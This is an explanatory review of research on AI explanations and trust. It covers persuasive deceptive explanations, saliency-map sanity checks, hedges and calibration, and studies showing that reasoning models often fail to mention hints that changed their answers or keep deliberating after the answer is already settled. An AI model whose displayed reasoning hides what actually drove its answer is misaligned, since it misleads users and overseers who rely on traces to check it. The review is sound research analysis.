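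The team also tried to make explanations more informative. Whenever the AI's confidence was low, they showed arguments for both its most likely and second most likely answers. In each set of reviews, the opposing argument appeared beside 7 of the 8 wrong answers and 18 of the 42 right ones, so wrong answers were about twice as likely as right ones to have one. People agreed with the AI less often when they saw the opposing argument, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI was still right in 18 of these 25 low-confidence cases, so extra suspicion could lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

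Participants liked these two-sided explanations anyway, at least when a human expert had written them. On the law-school questions, 63% of people who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. On the beer reviews, the figures were 70% and 57%. People who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate on either task.

Danry and colleagues isolated the effect of adding an explanation to a wrong verdict. Participants rated how true each of 20 statements was on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. Each headline had one honest explanation and one deceptive one that defended the wrong verdict. The researchers report 11,780 observations for news headlines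 and 589 participants in total, but the headline results must come from fewer people because some participants rated trivia statements instead.

A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the verdict's effect by more than 40%.

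Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and the paper's title features this result. The result is weaker evidence of persuasiveness than it sounds, because someone who already leans towards the truth has much more room to move away from it than towards it. False feedback could therefore shift ratings further even if it were no more persuasive. The comparison of explanations with bare verdicts avoids this problem, because both groups received the same false feedback.

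The researchers selected the explanations, preferring those closest in meaning to the headline, so the results apply to fairly good specimens.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

Persuasive explanations can make people trust an AI system even when its advice is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes this problem, which medical researchers sometimes call the "white box paradox". A white box is a system whose workings people can see, unlike a black box. The best-known test with clinicians is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023.

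In the trial, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from systematically biased models.

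With the standard model and its explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level. With biased predictions it fell by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations showed the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighting therefore had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

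The explanations in this trial failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, which is a problem for any regulator who hopes that explanations will act as a safeguard. People often cite the trial as evidence that explanations increase overreliance, but it doesn't show that they made the bad advice more persuasive.

Many other medical studies can't show whether explanations improve people's judgment or just make them more compliant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that simply made everyone more compliant would also have raised accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanations in medical imaging, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the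 eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the further gain was not significant.

### Evidence that people resist

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023) tested whether people would fall for made-up explanations. Eighty people read the lyrics and heard a clip of each of ten old Eurovision songs, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra, which was right half the time, and could change their guesses. For 40 of them, each prediction came with a paragraph by ChatGPT. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had mattered most.

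Seven of the 40 people who saw these bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. This difference is well within what chance would produce, so it is not good evidence that the explanations made people resist the AI. The data are compatible with explanations lowering the share of switchers by as much as 25 percentage points or raising it by as much as 10. In both groups, people switched on average in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any AI predictions, and three of its members knew several of the songs.

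Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody remarked that some explanations praised a singer's delivery, although participants had learned that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust. The bogus explanations may therefore have increased trust in the AI without changing what people did, but the numbers are too small to be sure of either.

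There is better evidence that people will rate a system lower for a bad explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 pictures that a fictional AI had labelled as cats or dogs. Some students saw highlights on sensible features such as ears and whiskers, some on background or plain fur, and some saw no highlights. The students who saw irrelevant highlights underestimated the system's accuracy, even though it got as many pictures right for them as for the other groups. Sensible highlights did not raise estimates above those of students who saw none. If the mere presence of an explanation always increased trust, both kinds of highlight should have raised the estimates.

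The study by Hunsicker and colleagues provides evidence for both sides. Its 218 participants read six job applicants' CVs, saw an AI's suitability score for each and gave their own score out of 100. Three of the AI's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each qualification had counted for or against the applicant. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. For example, it might show fluent English as a weakness, which anyone could check against the CV.

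People noticed the errors. They said the inaccurate scores were further from what they had expected, and their own ratings differed from those scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. Violated expectations accounted for part of this difference. The researchers had predicted that the charts would make the errors more surprising, but the charts didn't have that effect. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, while the charts made little difference to how close people stayed to the accurate ones.

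That last result is exploratory and the effect is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the inaccurate scores. The p-values are also too low for the reported test statistics, although the effect would still be significant with the correct ones. If the result holds up, people who realise that an AI is wrong may still stay closer to its answer when it comes with an explanation.

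### What might reconcile the results

There is only weak evidence for the strongest claim, that any text shaped like a reason will make people accept an AI's answer. It comes mostly from a photocopier study and a study of ten people using a diet app. There is better evidence that a plausible defence of a wrong answer often makes people accept it more, as Danry and colleagues found with headlines and Kim and colleagues found with trivia. The exceptions suggest that this effect depends on certain conditions.

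The effect of an explanation depends partly on whether users can see the AI's error for themselves, as they can when it mistakes a cat for a dog. In the book-review task, most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people read correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to discount the AI after watching it fail on easy cases. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, which rarely happens to someone who asks a chatbot for advice. The law-school questions were harder, and people were more likely to accept a good argument for the wrong option.

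Hunsicker and colleagues' participants could see the errors too, yet the charts still influenced them, perhaps because they had to answer with a number. A recruiter who decides that a score of 20 is too low still has to choose another score, and a chart full of supposed weaknesses gives her reasons to stay near 20. An influence of that size would often not show up in an experiment where people can only accept or reject.

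A flaw in the explanation itself can also make people wary, provided they recognise it. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when the reason didn't logically support the verdict, by 0.35 points, about as much as an explanation had added. Students saw that a patch of background doesn't identify a dog. The clinicians in the JAMA trial didn't benefit from equally revealing evidence, perhaps because a highlighted area on a chest X-ray is harder to interpret than a sentence.

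Spillner and colleagues suggest that their participants resisted because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This can't fully explain the resistance, because Danry and colleagues' participants also gave a first rating and then changed it considerably. The Eurovision participants had heard the songs and formed an opinion of them, whereas someone reading an unfamiliar headline may only be guessing.

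The effect may also depend on the stakes. In the photocopier study, the empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger, and Eiband and colleagues proposed testing whether placebo explanations also fail in high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. The experiments described here don't test this, because nobody in them faced serious consequences for being wrong, including the clinicians, who judged written cases.

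Higher stakes should make people examine a reason carefully enough to notice when it is empty, but they may still accept a plausible reason that is false, particularly when it is hard to check. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible to deceptive explanations, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more when a deceptive explanation supported it.

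## Displayed reasoning that does not show how the answer was reached

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in text before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, seems to have an advantage over an explanation written afterwards because it comes before the answer. It often contains false starts and corrections, so it reads like a record of someone solving the problem. If it is such a record, a reader can look for the step that went wrong. Otherwise, the reader may be checking steps that had little to do with the answer.

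### What faithfulness means for a reader

Researchers can measure how plausible an explanation is by asking its readers. Faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation describes the process that produced the output, is harder to measure because researchers have no readable record of that process to compare it with. Instead, they usually change something about the model or the question and check whether the explanation changes accordingly.

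Suppose the woman with pancreatic cancer mentions in her question that her sister, a nurse, thinks she should avoid fat. In its trace, the chatbot discusses enzymes and digestion and concludes that she should avoid fat, without mentioning the sister. If the chatbot would have given different advice without the sister's opinion, the trace is unfaithful, even if every sentence about digestion is true. The patient then mistakes her sister's opinion, repeated by the chatbot, for a second one. The repetition is much harder to recognise here than in O'Neill's example of the extra copy of the same newspaper.

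Faithfulness is also different from correctness, because a trace can accurately record bad reasoning or present a good argument that the model didn't use to reach its answer. A mathematician who can check every line of a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. Faithfulness matters more to people who can't check the steps, because they get only the impression that the answer came from careful work.

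### Heat maps that barely depended on the network

Researchers found this problem with images before they found it with text. A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains a network should change when the network does. They replaced the learned weights in trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights were left. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM barely changed.

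In a second test, the team shuffled the labels on the training images. The network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop's maps changed this time, but they still highlighted parts of the image that looked sensible. The researchers give the example of a CT scan. If its map stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

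These maps look convincing because they pick out the outlines of objects. When a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the map traces a bird, people readily conclude that the network based its label on the bird. But an edge detector, a simple program with no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps. Even careful inspection can mislead. With a method called integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for and against the label.

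Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain some of these failures. Standard test images often contain only one object, so even an untrained network's map may highlight it. They built images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop's map for the trained network covered only the object that mattered, while maps for networks without that training covered both. This makes the case against Guided Backprop weaker than it seemed in 2018, although Yona and Greenfeld still hold that nobody should explain a network with a method that doesn't depend on it. Someone looking at one map of one ordinary photograph still can't tell whether a network with random weights would have produced the same map.

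### Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

Researchers can test written reasoning by changing the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with added features that pushed them towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the positions of earlier answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

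*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tests whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. Young reports that traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases, and those from DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These figures cover only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, and the test checks only whether the trace acknowledges the hint, so they don't show that most of the reasoning these models display is false.

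Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Across the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies defined acknowledgment differently, and the model may have changed between them. The results also varied with the scoring method. An AI judge put the average for all 12 models at 69.7%, while a second automated method put it at 82.6%, and nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which was more accurate.

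Quoting one faithfulness figure for a model therefore makes little sense, and the differences between kinds of hint are more useful. In Young's study, traces acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The rate fell to 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and to 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Users often supply hints like the last two without meaning to, as the patient did when she mentioned her sister.

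Young also counted keywords separately in the traces and in the final answers, and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword counts are crude, since a trace can mention a hint without relying on it. But a gap this wide suggests that people who read only the answer miss most of the acknowledgments.

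Many people can't read the original trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace and keep the original to themselves. If the summary doesn't mention the sister's opinion, the reader can't tell whether it was missing from the trace or was dropped from the summary.

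### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakenly treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. A language model's computation is spread across a huge number of operations, so any readable account must omit most of it. As in earlier studies, the three small models they tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had influenced some of the answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

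The researchers also generated many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention it came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Some increase is inevitable with 16 attempts instead of one. The researchers reply that the rate hardly rose when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares, so the extra attempts can't account for the whole increase. That is a fair point, but it also means incompleteness doesn't explain why the traces omitted those two hints.

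The objection refutes the view that a trace which omits a hint must be mere decoration, but it is less help to users. The patient sees one trace, not 16, and she can't discount her sister's influence whether that trace is false or only incomplete.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

A trace can also mislead about when the answer was settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied traces that continue to weigh up the options after the answer is already predictable from the network's internal state. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at successive points in their traces and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

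- **Probe.** A small classifier, which the team trained for this purpose, reads the network's internal activity up to that point and estimates the probability of each option.
- **Forced answer.** The team cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- **Text monitor.** A second language model reads the trace so far and reports which option the text favours, or that it favours none. The instructions tell it not to solve the question itself.

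If the first two methods predict the answer long before the monitor can, the network has reached its answer before the text shows it. The team calls such reasoning performative. That term describes the model, whereas performative transparency describes the effect on readers, and one can occur without the other. For example, text that plays no part in producing an answer might still help someone check it.

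The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. One question was about what people meant by "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident in one option before the reasoning began, and its confidence stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

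The researchers summarise the gap as a performativity rate. They measure how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace, and average the difference between the two slopes. If both rise together, the rate is close to zero. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. Because the rate compares slopes, 0.417 doesn't mean that 42% of the text was performative. More directly, in 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish.

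On the hard GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at about the same pace, so DeepSeek-R1's reasoning there was largely genuine, with the answer emerging as the model wrote. GPT-OSS-120B showed a smaller contrast between the two benchmarks, with a rate of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Largely genuine reasoning can still include padding. When the team stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 80% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and needed only half the text.

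The method doesn't easily explain the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The team trained the probe on MMLU, and it was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond. A weak probe would make reasoning look more genuine than it is, but forcing an answer requires no training and produced the same contrast for DeepSeek-R1 (0.505 on MMLU against 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond). The monitor's instructions were to report no preference when in doubt, which delays its predictions and widens the gap, but the instructions were the same for both tests.

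What counts as hard depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could predict the answers of larger DeepSeek models earlier than those of smaller ones, and the smallest model needed much of its trace to reach an answer. If this pattern holds more widely, the reasoning that models display on any fixed set of questions will become less genuine as the models improve. A question can also be hard for the user and easy for the model. The patient can't work out for herself whether to avoid fat, so this is where she most needs to depend on the trace. But a large model may simply recall the answer, and its trace would then be least genuine.

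Visible changes of mind are more informative. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, steps that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation were about half as common when the probe had been confident throughout (2.0% of steps against 4.5%). A reader who sees repeated reversals has some reason to think the answer was in doubt. The timing of a reversal is weaker evidence, because the researchers found no consistent link between it and shifts in the probe's prediction. They also compared reversals only with the probe's confidence, not with whether the answer was right.

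### What people do when they see the reasoning

None of the experiments on hints or early answers involved readers. Palod and colleagues tested whether displayed reasoning helps people judge answers they can't work out themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, plus a fixed three dollars.

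The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, and the third saw a summary of that trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it. DeepSeek V3 wrote these arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

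According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's acceptance rates support neither claim as it stands. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from those rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accepted answers that were wrong |
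|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, and both groups were right about 60% of the time. But traces made people more willing to accept an answer, while two-sided arguments did not. The paper describes two-sided arguments as the only condition that reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in its results all four kinds of explanation reduced that share.

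The one-sided argument comes closest to the abstract's description. It raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8, and produced the lowest threshold. Its d′ was still higher than with the answer alone.

These differences could easily be due to chance. If every judgment were independent, each d′ in the table would have a margin of error of about ±0.36. The gap between traces and the answer alone is 0.41, with a margin of ±0.51, so the experiment can't establish that traces help people either. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged eight answers and half of all the judgments concerned the same four problems. Two of the groups have percentages that are possible only with 24 people, so the analysis seems to have left out one person from each.

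The best-supported claim is that one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers than two-sided ones. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). No other condition differed significantly from two-sided arguments on this measure. In the regression, overall accuracy was also higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but it did not differ significantly between two-sided arguments and traces (p = 0.933).

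Both significant results are fragile. When the researchers compared the percentages directly, the 95% intervals for both differences included zero. The regression's margins of error are also smaller than those from a simple comparison, which is odd because accounting for repeated judgments by the same people normally widens them.

Traces did fairly well among the people the experiment was mainly meant to study, those who can't verify the answer. When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided argument, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with a trace. These subgroups are even smaller, so the order of the last two means little, but the results don't support the idea that traces are especially harmful to people who can't solve the problem themselves.

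It is unclear why a trace might help such people. Palod and colleagues suggest that familiar problem-solving language persuades readers that the answer must be right, which would explain a lower threshold but not a higher d′. Another possible explanation is that readers notice reversals and loose ends, which Boppana and colleagues found more often when the network's confidence was low. Nobody has tested whether readers use these signs to judge answers.

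For the two-sided arguments, DeepSeek V3 had to write a case against every answer, including the correct ones, so the presence of an objection doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, the answer is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve a result. Such objections can help only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong. Even when Bansal and colleagues showed opposing arguments only for low-confidence answers, people's accuracy didn't improve significantly.

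### Traces that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They had accepted 86.7% of the answers when they said the reasoning had helped, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. With traces they called helpful, people accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones) of only 0.20. With traces they called unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.82. Most of the benefit of seeing a trace therefore came from traces people called unhelpful. Finding a trace unhelpful is a mildly useful reason to doubt the answer, since people found 49% of the traces for wrong answers unhelpful, compared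 with 38% of those for right answers.

People rated the trace only after they had judged the answer, so some may have called the trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer. This makes it hard to tell whether finding the trace helpful influenced their decision.

The comparison between conditions is less affected by this problem, and it shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. In 83.0% of cases, people said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for arguments on both sides, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for traces. Yet the trace, whatever its faults, was the only one of the four that DeepSeek-R1 had generated while working towards its answer. A developer who displayed whatever users said best helped them understand the model would pick the one-sided argument. A different model had written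 that argument afterwards, and people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it.

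## Hedges, percentages and other signs of uncertainty

Reversals in a reasoning trace give readers a hint of how sure a model is. A chatbot can also state its confidence, as in "I'm not sure, but" or "70% confident". These signals can be wrong on average, as when a chatbot displays "90%" beside answers that are right only 60% of the time. They can also be right on average but not help readers judge any particular answer.

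### Right on average and useless case by case

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 45 in 100 of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.45 should be right (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*).

Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of its answers right and displays "70%" beside every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but the figure is the same for right and wrong answers, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does a warning attached to every answer. Users learn how reliable the chatbot is overall, which is useful, but not which 30 answers in 100 to reject. The figure may also be wrong for every subject they ask about. If half the questions are about history, where the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and half are about medicine, where it is right 50% of the time, "70%" is correct overall but 20 points too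 low for history and 20 points too high for medicine. A patient who relied on it when asking about her diet would trust the chatbot too much.

The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, reflects both kinds of failure. Let p be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Grouping the answers by their stated confidence splits the score into three parts:

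Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between a group's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, averaged over all answers.
- **Resolution** is the squared gap between the share of right answers in a group and the share overall, averaged in the same way. It is high when the figures sort answers into reliable and unreliable groups.
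- **Base-rate uncertainty** is r(1 − r), where r is the overall share of right answers. It doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all.

Three chatbots each get 70 of 100 answers right. The second and third sort their answers into the same two groups but attach different figures to each group.

| | Constant | Sorted and calibrated | Sorted and overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence displayed | 70% on all 100 | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 100% on 60, 80% on 40 |
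| Answers that are right | 70 of 100 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The overconfident chatbot has the worst score, but its figures separate good answers from bad ones as well as the calibrated chatbot's do. A user who knew its record could read "100%" as 90% and "80%" as 40%, but one who didn't would probably accept the answers marked "80%", most of which are wrong. A developer can correct this fault by relabelling the figures, but that can't help the constant chatbot, which would still give every answer the same figure.

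Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p was its stated confidence. This equals one point for each right answer minus the Brier penalty, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Training cut the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

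A model with that accuracy could score about 0.23 by displaying "36%" every time. The untrained model did much worse than that. The trained model did better, so its figures must have had some resolution. The researchers wanted a signal that other software could use to look up evidence or withhold an answer, so these scores don't show how people would respond to the figures.

### How people read words and numbers

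Most chatbots express doubt in words, and words have no fixed probability. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also thought "possible" meant a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common in the study. Because people sometimes hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, a reader may take a chatbot's hedge as politeness.

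Numbers are less ambiguous than verbal hedges, but they create other problems. A figure such as 52% looks precisely measured even when it is a rough estimate, and people who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread it.

People generally rely more on an answer when its wording sounds more confident. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". For "I would answer it's", which expresses little doubt or confidence, the figure was 68%. But people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although the two phrases mean nearly the same. Every published percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so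 some of that gap may be chance. If even part of the gap is real, a developer could change how much people rely on a model by swapping one ordinary phrase for another.

### How informative hedges are

Chatbots don't hedge much. According to Ulmer and colleagues, when the Columbia Journalism Review asked several of them to identify news articles from excerpts, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Hedges could still be useful if they mostly appeared on wrong answers.

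Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this by asking five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in two forms, one complete and one with the main subject missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and recorded hedges such as "I think" and "might". The researchers hadn't asked the models to express uncertainty, so these were the hedges an ordinary user might see.

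The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is therefore about 2.2 (24.7 ÷ 11.1) when the model hedges and about 0.85 (75.3 ÷ 88.9) when it doesn't. About 518 of the 1,169 answers were wrong, so by Bayes' rule a hedged answer had about a 64% chance of being wrong, compared with about 40% for an unhedged one.

| | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an error | Chance of an error |
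|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reader sees the wording | | 0.80 | 44% |
| The answer has a hedge | 2.2 | 1.77 | 64% |
| The answer has no hedge | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% |

A hedge is thus a fair reason to doubt an answer, but readers have hardly any reason to trust an answer just because it lacks one. Out of 100 answers, about 17 would have a hedge. A reader who rejected all 17 would avoid 11 wrong answers and lose 6 correct ones, but would still accept 33 wrong answers among the remaining 83. A forecaster who knew only whether each answer had a hedge could improve the Brier score by about 3%, from 0.247 to 0.239.

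Sadi and colleagues also report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. This measures how often a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If answers are classified only by whether they contain a hedge, the wrong answer alone has one in about 22% of pairs and the right answer alone has one in about 8%. The other 70% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.57. The paper's own scale, which also separates plain statements from emphatic ones such as "definitely", gives 0.56.

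Hedges were even less useful when the question was vague. When a question left out its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers to vague questions and 16.4% of their right ones, a ratio of 1.7. For complete questions the ratio was 2.7 (22.3% against 8.2%). A model that answers a question about "this chief" has to assume which chief is meant, yet only 5.7% of answers to vague questions stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

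Several features of the study may make hedges look less informative than they are. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so an answer counted as unhedged might still have expressed mild doubt. They also disagreed a good deal about hedging at first, and agreed only after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. The models were instructed to give accurate and concise answers, which may have led them to add fewer cautions.

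The 44% error rate is also specific to this mix of questions. If a chatbot made errors on 10% of answers and hedged at the same rates, about 20% of its hedged answers and just under 9% of its unhedged answers would contain errors.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives more encouraging figures for the hedges themselves. When a model from the Qwen family wrote that it was confident or certain, its claims were right 79.9% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely" they were right 41.7% of the time, and with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. But 67% of its answers contained no such wording. Those were right 58.7% of the time, close to the 62% for all its answers, so readers could infer almost nothing from the absence of such wording. A model from the Llama family showed the same ordering, and only 29% of its answers lacked such wording.

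### Whether the words match the model's own confidence

Models may use hedges differently from people but consistently. A model might write "perhaps" only when its confidence is very high, and a reader who noticed this could learn to trust those answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions for this kind of consistency.

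Researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given phrase. If the average for "I think" was 80% in one batch of questions, it should be 80% in the next.

Within one set of questions, the averages predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with errors of 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. A reader who has learned what a model's "probably" means in trivia therefore can't assume it means the same in medicine.

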